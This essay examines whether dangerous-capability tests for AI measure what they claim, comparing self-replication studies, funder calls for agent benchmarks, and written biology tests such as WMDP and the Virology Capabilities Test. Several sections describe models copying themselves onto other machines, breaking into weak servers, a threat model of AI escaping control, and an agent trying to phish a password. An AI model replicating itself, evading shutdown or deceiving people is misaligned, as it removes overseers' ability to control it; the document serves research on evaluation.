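# Do tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure what they claim? Construct validity, consequential tasks and continuous scales

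## What dangerous-capability tests claim and what construct validity means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others place the model in a simulated computer network, or measure how well people do when working with it. AI companies run these tests on their leading models, and governments run their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state research body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

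The results can have legal consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of high-risk models take on considerably more obligations. The paper warns that if the benchmarks miss the risk, the classification may be meaningless and may give people a false sense of security. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether tests of intelligence and personality measure what they claim to measure, which they call construct validity. Researchers who study AI testing have borrowed much of their vocabulary from this work.

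### From a threat to a decision

The reasoning behind a dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, a stated path from an actor and a capability to a specific harm. One much-discussed threat model concerns self-replication. An AI model slips out of its developer's control, gets onto computers elsewhere, runs copies of itself there and goes on spreading, so that nobody can stop it by switching off a single machine. From that story the testers pick out a capability, here the ability to set up working copies on new machines. They write tasks that should call on the capability, run the model on them and record a score. They then infer something about the risk, and a company or a regulator acts on the inference:

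threat model → capability → tasks → score → inference about risk → decision

Each arrow represents an assumption. To get from the threat to the capability, testers assume that lacking the capability is what prevents the actor from causing harm. A model that can copy itself may still not spread at all if it cannot pay for computers or if defenders would spot it within the hour. To get from the capability to the tasks, testers assume that the tasks require all of that capability and little else. A score is informative only if the model performed near its best and the scoring rule counted the right things. To infer risk from the score, testers must also assume that behaviour in the test environment carries over to the outside world. The final decision depends on someone having set thresholds, the capability levels at which a developer or regulator has committed to take specific actions.

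Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do, so testers distinguish ruling a capability in (showing that the model has it) from ruling it out (showing that the model lacks it). Evidence for one is often useless for the other. If a model fails a task much easier than the real one, that is good evidence that it could not do the real one, but success on the easy task proves little. If a model succeeds at a hard, realistic task, that is good evidence that it has the capability, but failure may only mean that the task was harder than it needed to be.

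A model may also fail a test because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to get a model's best performance. Elicitation can change results considerably. One form of it is scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and helps it break work into steps. The AI Security Institute compared models with and without elaborate scaffolding on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. In late 2024, outside developers' best scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal set-up. A low score from a model with a minimal set-up is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability being tested.

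Saturation is the point at which models score so high on a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them. An easy test can rule out a capability when models fail it. Once every new model passes, the test can't be used that way, and a pass still doesn't show that a model has the capability. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. It matters for threat models in which a person does the harm. A model may have extensive knowledge of a dangerous subject and still give no uplift if a search engine would have helped that person just as much.

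### What construct validity is

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what researchers should investigate about a psychological test before publishing it. Its chief innovation was the term construct validity, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) then explained at length. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct that people take it to measure.

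Their working example shows when construct validity is needed. Suppose that scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when an examiner tells them they have failed an exam. An investigator who only wants to predict sweating needs only that correlation. But an investigator who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs evidence to distinguish this from rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator could check whether high scorers strike their friends as tense, whether they score high on an established anxiety scale, and whether the scores are unrelated to career aims, as they should be if the test doesn't measure ambition. Confidence in the interpretation builds from a pattern of such findings, including the absence of correlations that a rival explanation would predict.

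Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validity must be investigated whenever investigators accept no outside outcome and no defined body of content as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. Dangerous capabilities fit that description well. No responsible tester will release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, so nobody can collect the outcome that would settle whether it can.

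Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service argued in 1995 that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on it, not to the test itself (Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*). It is therefore more precise to ask whether a test supports a particular conclusion than whether the test is valid. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to AI using problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. High accuracy on these problems is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve textbook exercises in linear algebra, but poor evidence that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The further a conclusion goes beyond what was tested, the more supporting evidence it needs.

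Messick identified two main ways for an interpretation to go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, if a written virology exam is interpreted as a measure of the ability to help a novice make a virus, it leaves out laboratory work. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that requires answers in a strict data format, where a model that is bad at the format may look incapable of the task itself. They recommend measuring the formatting skill separately and comparing the results. Irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy, as when the test questions appear in the model's training data. In safety testing, a test that is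 too hard can hide a dangerous capability, while one that is too easy can raise a false alarm.

Several narrower terms describe kinds of evidence for or against an interpretation of a score. Content validity is how fairly the tasks sample everything the construct includes. Criterion validity is how well the score agrees with an outcome that matters outside the test, whether that outcome comes later or at about the same time. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other constructs. If a hacking test ranked models exactly as a general programming test does, that would be a reason to suspect it measured general programming. Ecological validity is how closely test conditions resemble the conditions in which the behaviour would matter.

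All of this assumes that the testers have defined the construct. Bean and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure. Several teams have defined self-replication, but their definitions differ.

### Self-replication under different definitions

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The team gave each model a scaffold with command-line access, told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if the system created a separate AI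 system that had the same functions and was still running at the end. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10.

In three of its trials, Llama failed to work out what replication required, and in one kind of failure it started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model. Another system shut down the server running its own model to resolve a suspected technical conflict. These failures show that the task required some planning and some understanding of how the system was put together. It required nothing beyond that, because the system began each trial in the folder containing its own files, on a machine it was free to use, with an explicit order to copy itself.

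Pan and colleagues at Fudan contrast their finding with reports from OpenAI and Google, which had rated stronger models at the lowest risk level for self-replication. The comparison is hard to interpret because the tests differed in two ways. Pan and colleagues altered the scaffold to make the model plan three steps ahead, so better elicitation may explain part of the gap. They also used a single task of their own instead of the companies' collections of smaller tasks.

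A follow-up in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested a larger sample of 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.) This time the definition stated the limit explicitly, requiring the copy to run "on a target device which it has access to". The team also defended its choice of task, arguing that some of the companies' tasks only required a model to install another open model, which could not go on to replicate, whereas the copies in its own test could. That is a fair complaint of underrepresentation, but the team's test also underrepresents the capability, because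 it leaves out how a model would get hold of a machine that nobody had offered it.

The AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, starts from what a model would need to do to spread across the internet. It has separate tasks for each of four parts: obtaining computing power, getting hold of the model's weights (the files of learned parameters), copying the model onto the new computers, and persisting there. On a group of 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled with copying and persistence. The Institute concluded that models were acquiring some of the necessary capabilities but were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.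 It added that the tasks were simplified versions of the real actions.

The two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about self-replication, mostly because they meant different things by it. Pan and colleagues showed that an AI system could make a working copy of itself, on request, on an available machine. Calling this a "red line" depends on a much larger claim, because self-replication is alarming when it leads to uncontrolled spread, and their experiment did not test most of what that would require. The Institute's construct is closer to the threat, but its score is an average over separate parts of the process, and it is not obvious how to infer from that average whether a model could complete the whole process.

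Suppose a model completed each of four stages 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). If it could make ten attempts with no consequences for failing, its chance of at least one complete success would rise to about 75%. Whether failures have consequences depends on whether anybody notices them, and scores on separate, simplified tasks don't measure how likely that is.

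Copying onto new machines was among the stages at which the Institute's strongest models of 2025 did worst, yet a much weaker model at Fudan made a working copy of itself nine times out of ten. The Fudan model only had to start the copy on the machine where it was already running, which may explain much of the gap. Two measures that are both called self-replication therefore gave conflicting results, so neither lends the other convergent validity.

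### Later tests with stricter definitions

By 2026 researchers had begun to test more of the sequence in one run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, required the model being tested to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start a copy that answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs, the same rate as a small downloadable Qwen model. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave that Qwen model a single instruction, and it produced a chain of three copies on machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

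This is far stronger evidence than the Fudan trials, since the model had to gain access for itself, but it still leaves out parts of the threat. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, because users have no access to the weights of those commercial models. The experiment therefore did not test whether a commercial model could steal its own weights. The downloadable models did copy their own weights.

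The same study illustrates the problem of irrelevant variance. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of its 82 runs. Air and colleagues excluded the refusals, which gives 12 successes in 36 runs, or 33%. Including them gives 12 in 82, or about 15%. The right figure depends on the construct. Refusals are irrelevant difficulty and should be excluded if the test is meant to measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them, but they should be counted if it is meant to measure how the product behaves as sold.

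The study also gives some reason to doubt that scores on single steps can substitute for a score on the whole task. One Qwen model took full control of the target server in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Another took control in 58% and produced a working copy in 33%. Ranking the two by hacking success would therefore put them in the wrong order for replication, though the samples are small, at 31 and 48 runs.

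Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports the same problem in much smaller models. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes in putting them together. A more capable downloadable model, GLM-5.2, completed the full cycle. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that in four of five trials it reached all eight machines of a test network that imitated cheap Android devices. The imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to hold it.

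Zhou and Freeman described the result as an upper bound on real-world success, but concluded that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiments had shown no self-replication and no hacking. Kurtzer is right about what happened in that network if the definition of self-replication includes breaking in and carrying one's own weights along. But the warning is a forecast, and it depends on the separate assumption that small models will keep improving at their past rate.

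The main tests differ in how much of the sequence the model had to carry out for itself.

| Test | How the model reached a new machine | One unbroken sequence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Already on a machine it could use | Yes | 5 and 9 successes in 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Testers granted access | Yes | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| AI Security Institute, RepliBench | Separate tasks for obtaining computing power | No | Under 5% in early 2023, over 60% by summer 2025 |
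| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Broke into a weak server | Yes | 0% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Open connection with no login | Yes, directed from a separate server | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

These single-sequence tests cover persistence less than any other part of replication. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) made persistence half of its definition of replication, with one scale for making a copy and another for keeping copies going across different computing environments. It reported that current models faced significant obstacles to lasting replication.

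### Ability, inclination and the final decision

All the results so far concern what a model can do when told to. In the threat model where an AI system escapes by its own choice, it must also be inclined to copy itself, and inclination is a separate construct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure it by giving 21 models ordinary operating jobs, such as keeping an online service fast under heavy traffic. Adding copies of the service was a legitimate way to do that job, so they checked whether a model added more than it needed. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same success rate, making copies successfully in all ten of their trials, but Qwen made too many every time and Claude never did.

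Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying weights, code and running environment onto other machines without supervision, but in their traffic task a model could make a copy with a single command to management software that the testers had provided. The perfect success rates are therefore very weak evidence of an ability to spread. Making too many copies may as easily result from poor judgement about how much capacity a service needs as from a drive to multiply.

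While these scores were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI changed the last step in the chain, from inference to decision. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the list of triggers in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. When Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, on a stricter definition than the one behind the "red line" headline, neither company's rules still tied that result to safeguards or release decisions.

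## The 2023 call for benchmarks with three requirements

Between June and October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances of various global catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on a particular risk. Others were superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. Participants disagreed widely about the risk from AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 7.5% among the most worried third and 0.01% among the least worried third. Yet both thirds expected the best AI models of 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

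A benchmark can't show which camp is right about the danger if both camps predict the same score. In November 2023 the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to fund benchmarks that could show this. Ajeya Cotra wrote most of the *Request for proposals* (2023), which invited teams to build tests for AI agents, which combine a language model with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. Grants would range from $300,000 to $3 million. Cotra and her colleagues gave priority to three properties: construct validity, consequential tasks (tasks that a system could do only if it could plainly have large effects in the world) and a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as models improve.

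The MATH and MMLU results later supported the complaint about existing tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the tournament's organisers compared the early predictions with what had happened. Models had done much better than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given the MATH outcome a probability of 9.3% and the MMLU outcome 7.2%, while experts had given them 21.4% and 25%. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

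### A question that divided the camps

By contrast, Cotra and her colleagues pointed to a question from a follow-up study. Participants estimated the probability that ARC Evals (a testing group now called METR) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise strategies for autonomous replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median estimate was 28.3% in the concerned camp and 1% in the sceptical camp.

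Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported a median of 25% among the concerned participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They had recruited two new groups of only 11 people each, so the contrast with MATH and MMLU compares different people in different studies. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and its staff had recommended some of the concerned participants.

The contrast still shows what a more useful test would look like. If each camp's prediction is its published median, a finding that models had these abilities would be 25 times as probable on the concerned view as on the sceptical one. A finding that they lacked them would be 75% probable on the concerned view and 99% on the sceptical one, which only slightly favours the sceptics. The participants' own forecasts followed a similar pattern. After a positive finding, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of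 the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI from 0.1% to 1%. After a negative one, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to about 23%.

Even so, such a test is unlikely to end the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This was still the best question they found for bringing the camps together. Questions about several impressive achievements did worse. One asked whether AI systems would, unaided, write five review articles for good academic journals and five apps that reached Apple's top ten. The answer would not have changed the risk estimate of the median member of either group. These were ten-minute forecasts by a handful of people, but they are evidence against the idea that any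 sufficiently impressive task would narrow the disagreement. The replication question probably did better because it described abilities that both camps connected with losing control of AI.

It also asked what a testing group would conclude, which is a judgement based on many tests rather than a single score. To have the same effect, a benchmark would need tasks convincing enough for both sides to accept the score as settling the matter.

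### Tasks that people would agree about

Open Philanthropy began its argument for construct validity with the gaps in existing benchmarks. Most put self-contained questions to a chatbot. Of the few that tested agents, some used video games or text adventures, and most of the others set simple errands such as finding a piece of information on a website. Open Philanthropy worried that sceptics and enthusiasts would draw very different conclusions from the same score on a game, because nobody knows what effect on the world a given level of chess corresponds to. It therefore preferred tasks that come up in real professions or in doing real harm, with as little simulation as possible. A team that wanted to use an artificial setting had to argue for its validity.

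The construct was very broad. Cotra and her colleagues wanted to know how much impact AI agents would soon have on the world, including whether they could replace people in large professions, cause mass destruction or greatly speed up research. Impact depends on much more than capability, which is the most a benchmark can measure. An agent might be able to do all of an accountant's work and still change little if firms didn't trust it or the law required a human signature. Open Philanthropy also funded trials, surveys and forecasts through a companion call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, but that closed after $2 million in grants, compared with $25 million for the benchmarks.

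The construct was precise in one respect, since the benchmarks were to measure how competently agents do a task when they don't refuse it. This settles in advance whether refusals should count as failures, a question that came up with GPT-5.4 in Palisade's replication study.

The second requirement was that tasks matter in themselves, because realistic tasks can still be trivial. Even if an agent handled every web errand perfectly, observers could still disagree about how close it was to doing anything important. Success at a task that matters in itself leaves much less to infer. Cotra and her colleagues cited a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. More modestly, they wanted each benchmark to include at least one task that would take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. *Two new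 RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (2023), the slides for a webinar about the call, suggested tasks such as hacking, up to the discovery of unknown software flaws, and medical diagnosis, up to cases that take several days.

An important task can still be an invalid test. In one version of Suleyman's test, the system starts with $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. A system that put the whole sum on a single fair bet at odds of nine to one would have a 10% chance of succeeding, with no business ability. To tell skill from luck, testers would have to run the task many times or look closely at how the system made the money.

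The word "consequential" also has an older meaning in the study of validity. Messick used it for the effects of using a test, such as what happens to the people an employer rejects because of their scores. These effects depend on what people do with the results, not on how important the tasks are. A quiz of trivial questions would have serious consequences in this sense if a regulator used it to decide which models to ban.

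Like other hard tests, consequential tasks are better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. An agent that can't build a profitable business may still be able to steal thousands of identities, and one that fails a five-hour task may have failed only in the last ten minutes. Open Philanthropy hoped that high scores would persuade sceptics and that low scores would reassure people who were worried, at least for a time. A benchmark made up only of very hard tasks could persuade sceptics, but low scores on it would be weak grounds for reassurance.

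### Making the scores rise gradually

The third requirement partly addressed this weakness. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, and a dangerous-capability test with such a jump would give almost no warning. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to prevent these jumps, but it suggested three approaches.

The first requirement was partial credit. In an earlier set of tests, METR's researchers had graded attempts only as complete, partially complete or incomplete, although agents took hundreds of actions on the harder tasks. In one test, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the target and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it built looked unconvincing. Cotra and her colleagues thought a finer score was possible. Experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came, or testers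 could count how often a person had to step in. Testers could also start the agent partway through the task and see whether it finished from there.

A benchmark could also include tasks of varying difficulty, from changing one feature in a small program to reorganising a large program. Easier tasks might imitate steps of the hardest task, or they might take a human expert less time. METR later based its time-horizon scale on how long tasks take humans.

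The remaining method was to choose tasks with an open-ended measure of performance. In most tasks in MLAgentBench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, the agent has to improve a small model or another piece of software. The improvement often has no obvious limit, so a better agent can keep scoring higher.

All of these would make a score smoother, but a smooth score is useful as a warning only if performance on the lower part of the scale predicts performance on the upper part. The phishing agent completed most of the steps, yet a suspicious target would have closed the page and lost nothing. In Palisade's study, partial credit for breaking into the server would have misranked the two Qwen models.

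Graded difficulty has a related problem when testers report only an average. If a benchmark has 18 short tasks and two consequential ones, an agent that completes only the short tasks scores 90% without doing anything that anyone would call dangerous. Reporting each level of difficulty separately would avoid this. Open-ended measures have no maximum score, but they don't show where danger begins either. Someone still has to decide how much an agent must improve a small model before the result would suggest that AI could speed up research as a whole.

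### What the funder would give up

To get these three properties, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up four others that benchmark designers usually want.

- **Low cost.** A single task could take hours, cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, and involve people.
- **Objective scoring.** Human graders could use their judgement where no automatic check would do.
- **Exact reproducibility.** The same agent could get different results on the same task, for instance because it was dealing with people who behaved differently each time.
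- **Many tasks.** Ten or twenty would be enough. WebArena, a benchmark of web errands, has 812.

Its reason was that realism makes all four harder to achieve. One of its examples was an agent that has to provide a good dinner for four people, one of them a vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours to prepare. The agent would order ingredients online, hire a cook and give instructions. A program can't grade the meal, and each cook will make it slightly differently.

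That trade-off is reasonable for a test meant mainly to show that something is possible, since one clear success may be enough, but it is worse for a continuous scale. If an agent succeeds at half of 20 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for 812 tasks. A benchmark of 20 tasks could easily miss a real improvement between one model and the next. Human grading is also a problem here, because a sceptic and an enthusiast may disagree about how "close" a failed attempt came, which is the kind of disagreement the benchmark was supposed to settle.

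### The objection that benchmarks speed up AI

A good benchmark gives developers something to aim at, and a high score may attract investors, so people who think AI is advancing too fast have a reason to oppose building one. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), Cotra published an email sent to 47 senior people working to reduce existential risk from AI, which said that the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner. But Cotra thought two benefits outweighed this harm. The tests could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and they would make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities.

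The survey was a check against the "unilateralist's curse", the risk that when many people could each take an action alone, the most optimistic will go ahead even though most of the others think it harmful. Thirty of the 47 people replied. Eleven were positive about the call, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. This is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the majority view in this group, though Cotra had chosen its members and 17 of them did not answer. The survey does not show how much the benchmarks would speed anything up, which nobody measured.

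Two of the published replies raised more specific doubts. Oliver Habryka leaned positive on the call, but thought its value depended on how much research on advanced agents the money would encourage. Nate Soares had no settled view. He feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding once a test found a dangerous capability.

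Soares's fear of false security fits Messick's idea of consequences, because the harm would come from a test that failed to measure what people thought it measured. Improving construct validity would not answer the other objection, that benchmarks speed up progress. A perfectly valid benchmark could do this, and might do it more than a poor one, because developers learn more from an accurate measure. The webinar slides suggested keeping some benchmarks private, which would help with this problem but make the tests harder for outsiders to check.

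Habryka's condition was hard to meet. Open Philanthropy excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, but it accepted that some grantees would improve agents while working out what existing models could do. Graham Neubig, who led a project it funded at Carnegie Mellon University, also co-founded All Hands AI, which makes an agent that writes software.

### The grants and the second call

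By July 2024 Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million and closed the call. The money supported LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The Carnegie Mellon project produced TheAgentCompany, which tests agents on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Open Philanthropy made two further grants for hacking tests, $2,077,350 for the *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and $800,000 for the *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks*.

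The British and American AI safety institutes soon ran two of the benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. When Open Philanthropy announced a second funding round in February 2025, in its *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations, it noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. It also noted that Cybench measured a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and did not test, for example, whether a model could discover the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw. By the funder's account, neither benchmark included tasks that would show a model to be capable of catastrophe.

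The new criteria were narrower and more demanding.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| What the tasks should measure | How much AI agents will soon affect the world | A capability that a plausible path to global catastrophe requires |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Probably days or more, and challenging for world-class experts |
| Meaning of a very high score | The agent could have large effects, good or bad | Compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm |
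| Continuous grading | One of three priorities | A bonus |

Linking each benchmark to a threat model was a clear improvement because it replaced an almost unlimited construct with one that critics could examine. Open Philanthropy now preferred a hacking test to a general programming test, and most of all wanted a test of whichever step in an attack was hardest for the attacker. It also wanted high scores to require the agent to find and link the necessary steps unaided, which would exclude a score like RepliBench's average over separate stages.

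The lower priority for continuous grading is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tasks because models were exhausting the existing ones so quickly. Its example was FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, on which leading models at first scored under 2% and OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%. But a benchmark on which every model starts near zero gives little warning before the first successes, and Open Philanthropy had wanted a continuous scale in 2023 to get early warning. The second call did recommend smaller subtasks to distinguish between weak models, which would help if testers reported those results separately.

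Graded difficulty had not made progress easy to predict either. Cybench's tasks range from fairly simple puzzles to ones that take people days. Yet in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Cybench was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was far off. Models ended the year 20 percentage points above that forecast. The scores may still have risen smoothly from model to model, since a continuous scale can measure progress to date without making the pace of future improvement predictable.

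The second call also defined construct validity to mean that high scores should go with high performance in the real world, and low scores with poor performance. The requirement for low scores is difficult to meet with tasks that world-class experts fail, because a model could fail every one of them and still be able to help an ordinary criminal break into a hospital's computers.

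## Written tests of dangerous biology knowledge

The simplest way to find out whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon is to ask it questions about biology. WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test are three written tests that do this. They differ in what they cover, from facts related to weapons to the reasons an experiment might fail. None of them covers the hands-on laboratory work that making a virus requires.

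### Three tests and their makers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, of which 1,520 are on biology. Each question has four options and one correct answer. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public test of the most dangerous information would spread it, so the questions cover related topics instead, such as published research that comes a step before the dangerous work. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that scores correlate with hazardous knowledge.

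Li and colleagues' one check on this claim used 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two downloadable models did about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, a procedure that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. But Li and colleagues also wrote that models with lower scores were less capable of malicious use, and results on another 122 written questions can't show that.

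GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports scores of 60% for human experts and about 87% for OpenAI's o1. Researchers were still using WMDP to test unlearning in 2026. The version *ICCU* (2026) describes has only 1,273 biology questions, so scores from different years may be based on different sets of questions.

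LAB-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy paid for, came from FutureHouse, which aims to automate scientific research. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) announced 2,457 multiple-choice questions that FutureHouse had developed in-house. They cover practical tasks such as finding results in papers, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. In one category, ProtocolQA, the question writers changed or removed a step in a published laboratory protocol, and the model has to work out what to correct. ProtocolQA has 82 questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

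The people in LAB-Bench's human baseline could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. At release, models did much worse than people on almost everything. Two months later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting protocols, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a harder successor, reported that by 2026 models were close to the maximum score or above human level in several categories.

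SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, created the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Test-takers read a description of an experiment, often with an image, and have to say what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

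Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match the areas they considered themselves most expert in. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

A revised version with 279 questions followed in July 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 downloadable models, including the company's own, on the 107 questions that need no image. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. GLM-5.2's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 answered a different set of questions, most of them with images.

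| Test | What counts as a correct answer | Human experts | Score at release | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology (2024) | One option in four | 60% | 81.6% (GPT-4) | About 87% (o1) |
| LAB-Bench, protocols (2024) | Multiple choice | About 79% | Well below experts | 75% (o1-preview, September 2024) |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | All the correct statements in a list | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 52.0% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
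| Revised version, text only (July 2026) | All the correct statements, from four to ten | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | – |

### How the format changes the score

Experts scored 60% on WMDP and 22% on the virology test. Much of the difference may come from how the tests are marked, so it does not show that virologists know less about virology.

WMDP questions have four options, so blind guessing averages 25%. Someone who knows none of the answers but can always rule out two wrong options will average 50%. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By that formula, the experts' 60% corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, and GPT-4's 81.6% to knowing about 75%.

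In the virology test, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time on a question with four statements, which can be marked true or false in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and about 0.1% of the time on one with ten, which can be marked in 1,024 ways. Guessing therefore explains very little of a score of 52%.

The strict rule also makes knowledgeable people look worse than they are. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. For someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The experts actually scored close to 22% and GPT-5.5 close to 53%, so a model could more than double the experts' score by judging 90% of statements correctly instead of 78%. This calculation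 assumes that the judgements are independent, which is probably not quite true, since one insight may settle several statements.

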